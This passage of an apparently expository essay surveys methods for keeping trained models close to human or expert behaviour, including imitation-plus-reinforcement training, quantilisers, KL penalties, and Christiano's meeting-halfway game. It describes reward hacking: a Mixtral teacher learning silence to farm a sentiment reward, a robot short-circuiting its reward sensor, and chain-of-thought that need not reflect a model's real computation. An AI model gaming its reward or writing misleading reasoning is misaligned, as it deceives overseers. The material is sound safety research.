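| Reinforcement only | 52.1% | 8.5% | 45.8% | 1,423 |
| Imitation only (best run) | 55.9% | 15.2% | 38.4% | 8,442 |
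| Imitation (best run), then reinforcement | 58.4% | 16.3% | 51.3% | 4,830 |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8% | 17.9% | 43.3% | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5% | 17.2% | 56.2% | 2,444 |

AMC and AIME are maths competitions, and MMLU-Pro tests reasoning across academic subjects. The two versions of CHORD were about equally good at maths, but the one with falling μ had adopted R1's wordy style almost completely and wrote two and a half times as much as the other. The version with token weights kept more of its own style and did much better on MMLU-Pro. Evidently, a model doesn't need to copy R1's style to get most of the benefit of R1's solutions.

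The models that only imitated R1 wrote more than R1 did. After one pass through the data, they averaged 9,966 tokens, and their accuracy on AMC was slightly lower than before training. According to Zhang and colleagues, performance during such training typically drops as the new style disrupts the old one, recovers as the model adapts, and then declines as it overfits.

### Rewarding each step for matching an expert's

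A worked solution can also supply the score. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split R1's solutions into their numbered steps. At each step, the model sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, writes some private reasoning, and then writes the next step. Its reward depends on how closely that step matches the expert's:

R = 2M/T

M is the number of elements in the matching stretches of the two steps, and T is the combined length of both steps. An identical step scores 1, a step with nothing in common scores 0, and a step in the wrong format scores −1. The private reasoning has no effect on the reward. Unlike a score for the final answer, this reward distinguishes a nearly right solution from a hopeless one, so the model can learn from problems it never solves.

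The reward compares strings without checking whether the mathematics is correct. If the expert writes "x = 4" and the program compares characters, the wrong step "x = 5" scores 0.8, while the correct step "4 = x" scores 0.6. Longer steps will usually get more sensible scores, but a step in the expert's wording will still score higher than an equivalent step in different words.

Deng and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 difficult questions. Imitating R1's solutions made the model worse than before training, and reinforcement learning on final answers helped only slightly. The step-by-step reward did substantially better than both, and following it with ordinary reinforcement learning worked best. The order of these two stages matters for obtaining human-like steps, because the final stage rewards only the answer and can undo what the model learned in the first.

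Work in 2026 has varied how much of the expert's solution the model receives. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trains models on hard problems by giving them the beginnings of solutions from a different policy. It also set the KL weight to zero in its comparison with LUFFY. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) guides the actions of a model that carries out tasks. It aims to intervene as little as possible and does not require complete expert solutions. For problems that involve images, *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) instead aligns the model with the expert's whole path from perceiving the image to reasoning about it, and gives each token its own weight.

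### Whose reasoning the models learned

The main expert in the experiments with LUFFY, CHORD and supervised reinforcement learning was R1, a language model. Zhang and colleagues also tried another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the expert and found that methods relying heavily on imitation could gain more when the expert's style was closer to the learner's. People contributed indirectly, through the text that V3-Base learned from and the solutions that annotators rewrote for R1.

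All three groups judged success mainly by accuracy, and none of their main results measures similarity to human problem solving. The closest measure is answer length, which Zhang and colleagues used to show how far each model had adopted R1's response patterns. The version of CHORD with falling μ came within 1% of R1's average length. In a project with human experts, matching their average length would be only weak evidence of human-like effort.

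The methods would work with human solutions, possibly from the expert transcripts in *Sudoku-Bench*, in place of R1's. But keeping only solutions with correct answers, as Yan and colleagues did, would remove the failed attempts from a human dataset, and these contain most of the evidence of how people go wrong. Supervised reinforcement learning would need someone to divide a person's speech into steps, and would reward the model for reproducing that person's phrasing.

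The models were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whereas R1 has 671 billion. A more capable model solves more problems unaided and so depends less on an expert for its first successes. It might then settle into its own method before the human solutions influence it much.

### Readable reasoning and the computation behind it

As with the Sudoku traces, human-sounding reasoning may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The text is part of that computation, because the model generates each token from the tokens before it. R1-Zero's training suggests that the text helps, since accuracy jumped when DeepSeek allowed longer answers. But text can help in ways that don't depend on what it means to a reader. A sentence might store an intermediate result in a form that nobody would recognise, or give the model more steps of computation before it answers.

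Deng and colleagues cite work that stresses the logical structure of a chain of thought over its factual accuracy, because models can learn from demonstrations that contain factual errors. A student who learned algebra from examples with wrong numbers might have picked up the form of the argument. This may be harmless, but it means that plausible statements in a model's trace are weak evidence that the model relied on them.

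DeepSeek's experiment with the language reward is harder to interpret. Changing the language of the reasoning left maths accuracy about the same. The model may be able to carry out the same reasoning in one language as well as in two, or the exact wording may matter little to how it gets its answer.

R1's training data give a more specific reason for doubt. Annotators and language models rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning to sound like a person thinking, and at best the rewrite was faithful to the original text. For some tasks that involved no explicit reasoning, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 write a possible chain of thought before the answer, with instructions to use short paragraphs and a natural, conversational tone. R1 learned to produce text like this. DeepSeek also instructed the model that wrote the final summaries to stay consistent with the chain of thought and add no new steps, but this only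 concerns whether one text matches another.

Supervised reinforcement learning separates the private reasoning from the visible step more explicitly. It rewards only the visible step, so the private reasoning could be a mathematical argument or an attempt to guess what R1 would write next. If the same method used human solutions, a model could receive full reward for human steps chosen for reasons no human solver would have.

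Besides changing the puzzle, a developer can test a stated reason by changing the model's own text. If the model rules out a 7 and gives as its reason that the column already has one, the developer can edit that sentence to mention a 5 instead and let the model continue. If it still rules out the 7 without correcting the sentence, that sentence probably wasn't the reason. If it corrects the sentence first, it may have rechecked the grid, as a careful person would.

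Another test checks whether the chain of thought mentions a misleading hint that changed the model's answer. The developer adds a wrong answer to the prompt, attributes it to an expert, and selects the problems on which the model switches to that answer. The developer then measures the share of chains of thought for these problems that mention the hint. If the share is low, the reasoning often leaves out an important cause of the answer. A high share is less conclusive, because the model may mention an obvious hint and still omit subtler influences.

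Scoring the chain of thought makes both tests harder to interpret. In R1's final training stage, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the summary alone, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored safety on the reasoning as well. A model can earn the same reward for harmless-looking reasoning by changing how it reasons or by changing only what it writes. A reward for human-like reasoning would have the same weakness. Training for solutions that a reader can check suffers less from this, because a sound argument is useful even if the model found its answer some other way.

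## What staying close to an imitator guarantees

A penalty for departing from an imitation policy, like a reward for human-like reasoning, can change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. Safety researchers have mostly valued the penalty because a system that stays close to a good model of people should seldom do disastrous things. Several theorems address how often such a system acts harmfully, which is a separate question from whether it uses human methods.

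### The quantiliser's bound

A quantiliser samples from the best-scoring fraction q of the imitation policy's actions, so it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the imitation policy Q does. Let c(x) be the harm done by action x, on a scale where zero means no harm. Then

E_P[c] = Σ P(x)·c(x) ≤ Σ (Q(x)/q)·c(x) = E_Q[c]/q

Expected harm is therefore at most 10 times the imitator's for a 0.1-quantiliser and 100 times for a 0.01-quantiliser. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or include it in the score, as long as the imitator rarely causes it. MIRI says that quantilisers are optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on expected harm.

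One objection to agents that only look for a good enough result is that they might build an unrestricted optimiser to do the job. The bound also limits this risk for a quantiliser. If Q would build such an optimiser once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantiliser would do so at most once in 100,000.

The derivation works for any policy whose largest ratio P/Q is known. In the earlier example with three actions, the best policy under a KL penalty made the rare trick 43 times as common, so that policy's expected harm is at most 43 times Q's.

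### When the bound becomes empty

Suppose the harm is an accident that either happens or doesn't. The bound on its probability depends on both q and the imitator's own record:

| q | Imitator has an accident once in 1,000 | Imitator has an accident once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1% |

A bound of 100% guarantees nothing, since no probability can be higher. The quantiliser that always solved the Sudoku needed a q of about one in a million, so it could cause a harm on every attempt without exceeding the bound, even if Q causes that harm only once in a million attempts.

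The bound also does not cover a harm that takes several steps if the agent quantilises each step separately, because the increases in probability multiply across steps. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles sequential tasks by applying quantilisation to the choice of a whole policy.

A limit on the KL divergence protects less than a limit on the largest ratio between the model's probability for an outcome and the imitator's. In the Sudoku example, a KL limit of 1 let a one-in-a-million outcome happen about 10% of the time. A limit of 1 on the log of the largest ratio would allow it at most 2.7 times in a million.

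Carey examines a less obvious gap. Let a system's true performance be the designer's score U plus an unknown remainder I, which covers everything the designer left out. The guarantee assumes that this remainder averages at least −k when people act. The reasoning, as *When to use quantilization* explains it, is that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. If the remainder never exceeds c, the quantiliser's average performance is at least

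E_P[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)·c

With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss is at most 0.1 if the remainder is never positive. If the remainder can be as high as 1, the limit rises to 9.1, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. The limit rises because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms in the human average, and a quantiliser may keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones.

Carey also proves that if the remainder has a lower limit but no upper limit, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives the best guarantee. If it has neither limit, only pure imitation gives any guarantee.

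### Protection against false scores

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, studied agents that receive false scores in some situations. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score. If any score might be false, the robot can't tell whether the false score is the one it gets in the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that in this case every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

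They get a better result by assuming that at most a fraction f of situations have false scores and that good situations are common. Specifically, for any threshold δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of situations have a true score below δ. The agent must also be able to reach every situation and stay in whichever one it chooses. The agent tries them all, then settles in a random one with an observed score of at least δ.

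At least a fraction 1 − δ of situations qualify, so if a fraction f of all scores are false, the agent chooses a situation with a false score with probability at most f/(1 − δ). When the score is true, the agent earns at least δ. Setting δ to 1 − √f therefore gives an average true score of at least (1 − √f)². The agent loses at most about 0.06 out of 1 if 0.1% of the scores are false, but could lose up to 0.53 if 10% are false.

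In a small grid world with one false tile, an ordinary reinforcement learner spent nearly all its time on that tile and earned a true score of at most 0.03. Quantilisers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 when the grid had four real goals, but only 0.05 to 0.38 when it had one. Their scores varied widely between runs because a quantiliser that settles on the false tile earns almost nothing.

This agent has no human data. It resists a misleading score because good situations outnumber false ones, so such resistance is not evidence that a system behaves like a person.

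### Close to the copy but far from the person

The quantiliser's bound depends on how much harm Q causes, and Q is only an estimate of what people do. Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio, Marcus Hutter and Stuart Russell show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* how badly relying on such an estimate can go wrong.

Their simplest example uses two coins. The person's coin never lands heads. The coin of the imitator, Q, lands heads, say, 1% of the time, and the trained policy P uses the same coin as Q, so D(P‖Q) is zero. The divergence of the person from Q, which imitation training tries to reduce, is only 0.01. But the divergence of P from the person is infinite, because P sometimes produces heads and the person never does.

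Optimisation can widen such a gap even when every divergence is finite. Suppose a person takes some action once in a billion times, Q overestimates this as 1%, and optimising the score leads P to take it half the time. P's divergence is then 1.6 from Q and 9.7 from the person. A developer who monitors only the first figure would think the policy was much closer to human behaviour than it is. The theorem that limited piKL-hedge's divergence in Diplomacy has the same limitation, since it bounds divergence from the imitation policy and not from the players.

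### Why new situations weaken the penalty

The coin example leaves open whether a good imitator would make such errors. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that even an ideal one would. They consider a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how a person acts, weights them by how well they have predicted the person so far, and averages their predictions. Each hypothesis is a computer program, and every extra bit of length halves its starting weight, so the imitator favours simple explanations. Their main theorem concerns an event that has never happened before:

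1. Take any hypothesis about the person. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the new event happens, and from then on predicts that the person will pursue a near-maximal score.
2. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognising the event, calculating the score and searching for good actions. Call this extra length Δ bits.
3. Because the event has never happened, both programs have predicted the person equally well. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, so the second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
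4. The same is true of every hypothesis. In total, the imitator must therefore give a weight of at least 2^−Δ to the possibility that the person will now start optimising.
5. P can exploit this possibility by optimising from then on. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most Δ·ln 2 nats, however long it continues. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.)

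If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, for example, the total divergence from the imitator would be at most 693 nats. At the Pixelis controller's target of 0.15 nats per token, a model could reach that total in about 4,600 tokens. An agent can also save its allowance by imitating people until something new happens.

More human data hardly helps, because the limit on the penalty depends on the data only through the length of the shortest description of an event that hasn't happened yet. Such an event can be as simple as the arrival of the billionth step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this shortest description eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

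The theorem shows that an agent can behave near-optimally in new situations while diverging little from the imitator. This is dangerous only if a near-maximal score requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward, and the agent can work out how to do it.

Using total variation instead of KL would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if total variation from Q is limited or penalised, only score-maximising actions become more likely than under Q, even if Q perfectly imitates a trustworthy person. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could take a score-maximising action 1% of the time, even if no person would ever take it. If the KL divergence is finite, by contrast, the agent never takes an action to which Q gives zero probability.

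### A language model as teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. The model played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built from it played the teacher. A second model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The original Mixtral also served as Q.

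A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed total budget of divergence for each conversation, either 10 or 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, because when the teacher was silent the student often was too, and an empty reply earned a reward of 0.5 for neutral sentiment. Empty turns also used very few tokens, so the agent could collect many of these rewards before the conversation reached its 256-token limit. With a budget of 20, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns.

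Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent named first.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 10 against original Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget of 20 against original Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget of 20 against budget of 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but the margins are large, and a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student is plainly worse.

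The budgets were also quite strict. Under a limit of 10 nats, anything the agent always does must have a probability of at least one in 22,000 under Q. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text than from Mixtral itself, as in the coin example.

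### Why the total matters more than the rate

The agents used most of their budget on the first few replies. Once the conversation contained several empty turns, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used very little of the budget.

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent with a budget of 10, and were more frequent with a budget of 20, because the agent only had to diverge once to change the conversation and then had longer to benefit from the change.

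Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the average divergence per token is low. Developers should report the total divergence over a conversation or solution, and look at where it occurs.

### Rare but enormous errors in the score

Errors in the score can also cause failure. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso treat the score as the sum of true quality and an error. They find that whether a KL penalty protects against the error depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

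An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the probability is 1/t² for t above 1. Only one in a trillion of Q's outputs has an error above a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10 points, yet diverges from Q by only about 0.00015 nats. With rarer and larger errors, the score can rise without limit while the divergence approaches zero. The policy almost always behaves exactly as Q does, so its true quality may be no better.

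If the probability that the error exceeds t is instead e^−t, the error is light-tailed, and raising the average by 10 points requires at least 7.6 nats of divergence from the imitator. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering the penalty weight can raise true quality without limit when true quality and error are independent and light-tailed and true quality has no upper limit. They acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

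They obtain similar results for choosing at random among outputs that score above a threshold, which is essentially what a quantiliser does. If errors are independent of quality and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually selects outputs only for their errors. Average quality then falls back to that of Q, so the optimisation achieves nothing, although the quantiliser's limit on harm still applies.

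To see which kind of error occurs in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score text for language-model training. They scored tens of thousands of random and model-written sequences, and also searched for high-scoring ones. Most results looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The best sequence from the search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was very improbable. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02.

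This is reassuring about those two models, but it may not hold for every future score. The theorems show only that bad policies with low divergence exist, and training might never find them. A score with a fixed maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer, rules out this failure but not others, since the Mixtral teacher's sentiment reward also had a maximum of 1.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It sets aside hypotheses whose weight is too low, then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it. Suppose three hypotheses remain:

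| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The probabilities for the three actions add up to 0.8, so the imitator asks a person what to do the other 20% of the time. An ordinary average of the hypotheses would have given action C a small probability, which an optimiser could increase.

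The proof is short. If the true description of the person is among the remaining hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. The ratio of P to the imitator is then at least as large as the ratio of P to the person for every action, so

D(P‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ D(P‖person)

Any policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. In particular, the policy will never do anything the person would never do. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that a low enough cut-off keeps the true description in the set with any chosen probability below 1.

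The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Nobody knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it efficiently. A group of separately trained models might serve as the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same possibility might be missing from all the models. The cut-off also has to be lower than the starting weight of the true description. That weight would be tiny if describing a person takes a long program, and a lower cut-off keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help.

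In an unfamiliar situation, the system may refuse to act and ask for help instead. These requests become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite, but the decline may be slow. A probability that falls as 1/√t would meet this condition, and after 10,000 steps the system would still ask for help about once every 100 steps. Staying this close to people also limits how far the system can surpass them.

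### How far the warnings apply

The strongest negative result concerns an imitator that nobody can build, because it considers every computable hypothesis. A neural network learns from finite data and may never represent the possibility that a person will suddenly start optimising. Cohen and colleagues reply that the imitator is an idealisation of careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should worry anyone trying to approximate it. This is a fair warning about a trend, but it gives no estimate of how large a budget is safe for an existing model.

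The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can steer a predictive model into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, with little penalty for departing from the original model. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score, so the result doesn't show that high-scoring policies are generally simple.

This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's argument that pure imitation is probably safe. A pure imitator samples from Q and would almost never act on a hypothesis with a weight of 2^−1000, whereas an optimiser searches for whatever scores well and may find and amplify that hypothesis.

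Recent work has mostly tried to repair the score instead of the imitator. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that when the score is uncertain, a designer who uses a KL penalty can replace it with a single cautious score:

−γ·ln E[e^(−s/γ)]

Suppose an answer has a 90% chance of deserving 1 and a 10% chance of deserving 0. Its average score is 0.9, but its cautious score at γ = 0.2 is 0.45. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar pessimism to best-of-n sampling and proves a benefit in a simplified setting that it describes as unrealistic for language models.

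*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty keeps a learned score accurate but also limits how much the model can learn. Its method instead steers training towards policies whose score changes little when the policy changes slightly, on the expectation that the score is more reliable there. In experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, adding a KL penalty to an already pessimistic score worsened the results because the penalty excluded good policies far from the starting model.

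These methods may be better than a KL penalty for someone who only wants good answers. They wouldn't necessarily have helped the Mixtral teacher, since a neutral rating for an empty reply is arguably correct.

### No term for the method

The bounds in these theorems depend on the probabilities of outputs, their scores, the harm they do, and the description length of a hypothesis or event, but not on how P computes its outputs. Two programs that give every trace the same probability therefore have the same divergence from Q and the same bound on harm, even if only one of them works the way a person does.

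A designer can make the quantiliser's bound cover part of the method by counting a machine-like trace as the harm. If Q produces such traces once in 10,000 attempts, a 0.1-quantiliser produces them at most once in 1,000, which would be a useful guarantee about what the system writes. For the Sudoku, the bound guarantees almost nothing. A quantiliser that solves every puzzle needs a q about as small as the probability of a machine-like solution under Q, so the upper bound on the probability of such a solution is about 1.

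The pessimistic imitator would do better on such a puzzle if the person never wrote a machine-like trace, because P couldn't write one either. It would have to solve the puzzle with steps the person might have written, or ask for help. It could still choose those steps using a calculation no person could carry out.

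## Having humans solve the problem in a way the system can copy

The methods so far take human behaviour as fixed and change only the system. This is a problem when the system can't do a task the way people do it, however long it trains. In Christiano's "meeting halfway", people also change how they do the task.

### A robot that copies only the failures

*Against mimicry* describes a hypothetical person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

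The person never takes ten seconds to stack the blocks successfully, so a ten-second success has zero probability under human behaviour. If the robot ever stacks the blocks, D(robot‖human) is infinite. If it always fails, D(robot‖human) is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0, so a robot that fails every time is the closest imitation by this measure.

Failing also scores better than stacking slowly on other measures. A robot that always fails matches the person's result in 5% of trials, while one that always stacks slowly never does. A judge who saw single attempts, half of them the robot's, could correctly identify who made 97.5% of them if the robot always failed, and all of them if it always stacked slowly. Behavioural cloning gives no guidance here, because D(human‖robot) is infinite whatever the robot does.

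Adding a score does not help if the imitation policy is accurate, because no score can outweigh an infinite penalty. If the imitation policy wrongly gave slow stacking a probability of one in a million, and a finished stack scored one point, the best policy would stack the blocks half the time at a weight of about 0.092, but only because of that error in modelling the person.

The trainer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. A guarantee that the robot would only do what the person would do would therefore rule out the useful behaviour. Christiano thought it was sensible to fall back on maximising a score, but he also looked for a way to make imitation work. Here, the person can slow down. If they always succeeded in ten seconds, a robot that did the same would have zero divergence from the person.

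### A game for three players

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this idea into a game between Hugh, a human, Arthur, the AI system in training, and Eva, a second AI system that acts as judge. Each round works as follows:

1. Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task.
2. Eva examines the results and guesses which is Hugh's. Training rewards Eva for correct guesses.
3. Training rewards Arthur when Eva mistakes its work for Hugh's. Arthur gets no separate score for doing the task well.
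4. Hugh finds out what gave him away and changes his approach. He must always complete the task, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.

In the blocks example, Eva would first learn that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Once Hugh slowed to ten seconds, speed would no longer identify him. But Hugh has to succeed every time, so Eva could still identify Arthur by its failures, and training would push Arthur towards slow successes. The game settles when Eva can no longer tell the players apart, or when neither Hugh nor Arthur can find a way to look more like the other.

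Without Hugh's part, this is ordinary adversarial imitation, in which one model learns to produce human-like behaviour and another learns to distinguish it from human behaviour. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the scheme with a 2004 method by Abbeel and Ng, in which Eva's classifier serves as the reward for a reinforcement learner. Suppose a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then wastes its time trying to collect stars and scores badly, even if it could have matched the person's score by other means. In Christiano's version, the person stops collecting stars and Eva has to find another difference.

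Eva also has to train on Arthur's earlier strategies. If it trained only on the latest one, Arthur could return to an old strategy that Eva no longer recognised, and the two could keep cycling through the same strategies.

### The methods they share

Christiano describes what this game can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. A task is in the intersection if each of them can do it in a way that Eva can't tell from the other's. The intersection can be smaller than either player's own abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but no way of moving is in the intersection because Eva can tell walking from crawling.

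Suppose the game settles and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always does the task, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's classifier also labels each successful method as Hugh's or Arthur's. Hugh would switch to any successful method he could find that was labelled as Arthur's, and Arthur would switch to any it could find that was labelled as Hugh's. The game can therefore fail only when neither can find a successful method labelled as the other's.

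This division depends on what each player can learn, not just on what it could do in principle. Arthur might be capable of a human method that it never learns in training. Christiano claims that a failed game means Arthur can't do the task in a human-like way, but he presents this as an intuition, not a theorem.

Sudoku shows how much the result depends on the system's method and on what Eva sees:

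- **Mass elimination.** Suppose Arthur strikes out impossible digits all over the grid, as Lee and colleagues' program does. Eva could soon tell its traces from Hugh's. But Hugh can do the same elimination with a pencil, so they share a method on any puzzle that elimination can solve.
- **Trial and error.** If Arthur can only solve puzzles by making and undoing millions of guesses, Hugh can't produce a similar trace by hand. If Arthur can't learn Hugh's deductions either, the game fails.
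- **Finished grids only.** Eva would see identical grids even if the players' methods had nothing in common, so Arthur would have no reason to change.

Success with mass elimination would also change what "human-like" means. Arthur would solve puzzles in a way that a person had used and could check, but Hugh would have adopted that method to suit the machine. A designer who wants a system that solves puzzles as people ordinarily do has to limit how far Hugh may depart from his usual method, and the scheme includes no such limit. Hugh's adapted method may be good enough for a designer who mainly wants to follow and check the steps. The designer could also use Hugh's traces to train a better imitation policy for the penalised objective.

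### What the scheme asks of Eva and Hugh

The argument depends on Eva recognising success. Nobody has to define success formally, which is useful for tasks such as writing a clear explanation, but if Eva couldn't tell a clear explanation from a confusing one, Arthur could pass with either. Christiano also notes that experiments with adversarial training had shown that the judge and the system it judges need to be roughly evenly matched.

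Hugh needs to understand what Eva detects. If Eva is a simple linear classifier, he may be able to read the weight it gives to each feature. If Eva is a large neural network, he would need detailed feedback for trial and error, a more transparent classifier, or explanations of Eva's decisions. Eva can stop updating its classifier before Hugh starts, so that he has only one to study. He may also need AI help to move like Arthur, for example by giving an avatar instructions such as "move to point X" instead of controlling every movement.

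This takes a lot of human work, so Christiano suggests letting the trained system act alone most of the time and checking it occasionally, either at random or when another system flags a possible mistake. During a check, Hugh works out his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which action is whose. Arthur chooses each action to do as well as possible in such a check, although most actions are never checked.

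The intersection also limits how capable Arthur can become. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by bootstrapping, in which Hugh does the task with AI assistants and Arthur learns to match what they do together. He was less confident about this than about bootstrapping in his related proposals. The game also doesn't constrain Arthur's hidden computation, since Eva can only compare what it sees.

Christiano argued for the scheme mainly on safety grounds. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, so Hugh makes all the decisions about how to achieve the task in the real world. If Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can also treat that action as a sign that Arthur produced it. In a later online discussion, Christiano listed meeting halfway and quantilising with a KL constraint as ways to stop reinforcement learning from exploiting an overseer's weaknesses. He thought both were tricky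 but might help. He was more concerned that the weaknesses would need fixing anyway, because a competitive system must be able to search many actions for the one the overseer rates highest.

### Judges that compare a system with fixed experts

No one appears to have published an implementation of the full game, in which Hugh, Arthur and Eva all adapt to one another. Researchers have tested parts of it, usually leaving the human part fixed.

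*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a reasoning model against a critic that learns to tell the model's answers from experts' answers. The method is meant for tasks where expert examples are plentiful but a program can't check the answer, such as questions on Stack Exchange. The model and the critic both adapt during training, but the experts' answers are fixed, so the experts are not asked for a different demonstration if they do something the model can't.

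*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a judge to accept expert reasoning traces and any of the model's own traces that reach the right answer. The judge also learns to reject traces with wrong answers and deliberately corrupted copies of expert traces. A correct solution therefore counts as a good example even if no person would use its method. This may teach sound reasoning, but it removes the pressure towards human methods that Eva is supposed to provide.

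*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) also rewards its judge when its judgments match whether the final answer is correct. The judge scores short slices of the reasoning, because language models are often unreliable when they assess traces thousands of tokens long. Scoring slices would also suit Christiano's game, because Hugh could see which steps had let the judge identify him.

### Solutions that a weaker judge can check

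Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested a game that rewards a large model for solutions that a smaller model can check. They used grade-school maths problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. The small model, the verifier, learns to recognise correct solutions. The large model, the prover, is rewarded in its helpful role for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers, both helpful and sneaky.

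They then gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover's solutions became harder to judge and eventually largely unintelligible. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before training, and the prover solved many more problems, though still fewer than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

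The size of the verifier mattered, as Christiano's remark about parity would suggest, although exact parity did not work. Training went well when the verifier's own training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. Training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the amounts were equal, the verifier did not become harder to fool in later rounds, and the solutions were poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues caution that untuned settings might explain both failures.

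In this study, people only judged the results and did not change how they solved problems. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility as whether someone can check a solution, regardless of how the model found it, so a legible solution can use a method that no person would have chosen.

### Systems that adapt to a weaker partner

A stricter test is whether someone else can take over halfway through. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried this in team chess, where each team paired a strong program with the weakest Maia model. In the tag-team version, a coin flip before each move decided which partner played it. In the hand-and-brain version, the strong program chose the type of piece and Maia chose the move.

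They built strong partners that took Maia's likely moves into account and played them against teams led by Leela, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Their best tag-team program won 66% of the points in teams but only 14% alone against Leela. In hand-and-brain chess, the best program was Maia with tree search, which won 60% in teams but only 0.5% alone. Being a good partner for a weak player is evidently a different skill from playing well alone.

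An analysis of individual moves found that the tag-team programs gained from tricking the other team's Maia into mistakes as well as from cooperation. The weaker partner was a fixed model of human players, so it could not learn from its stronger teammate.

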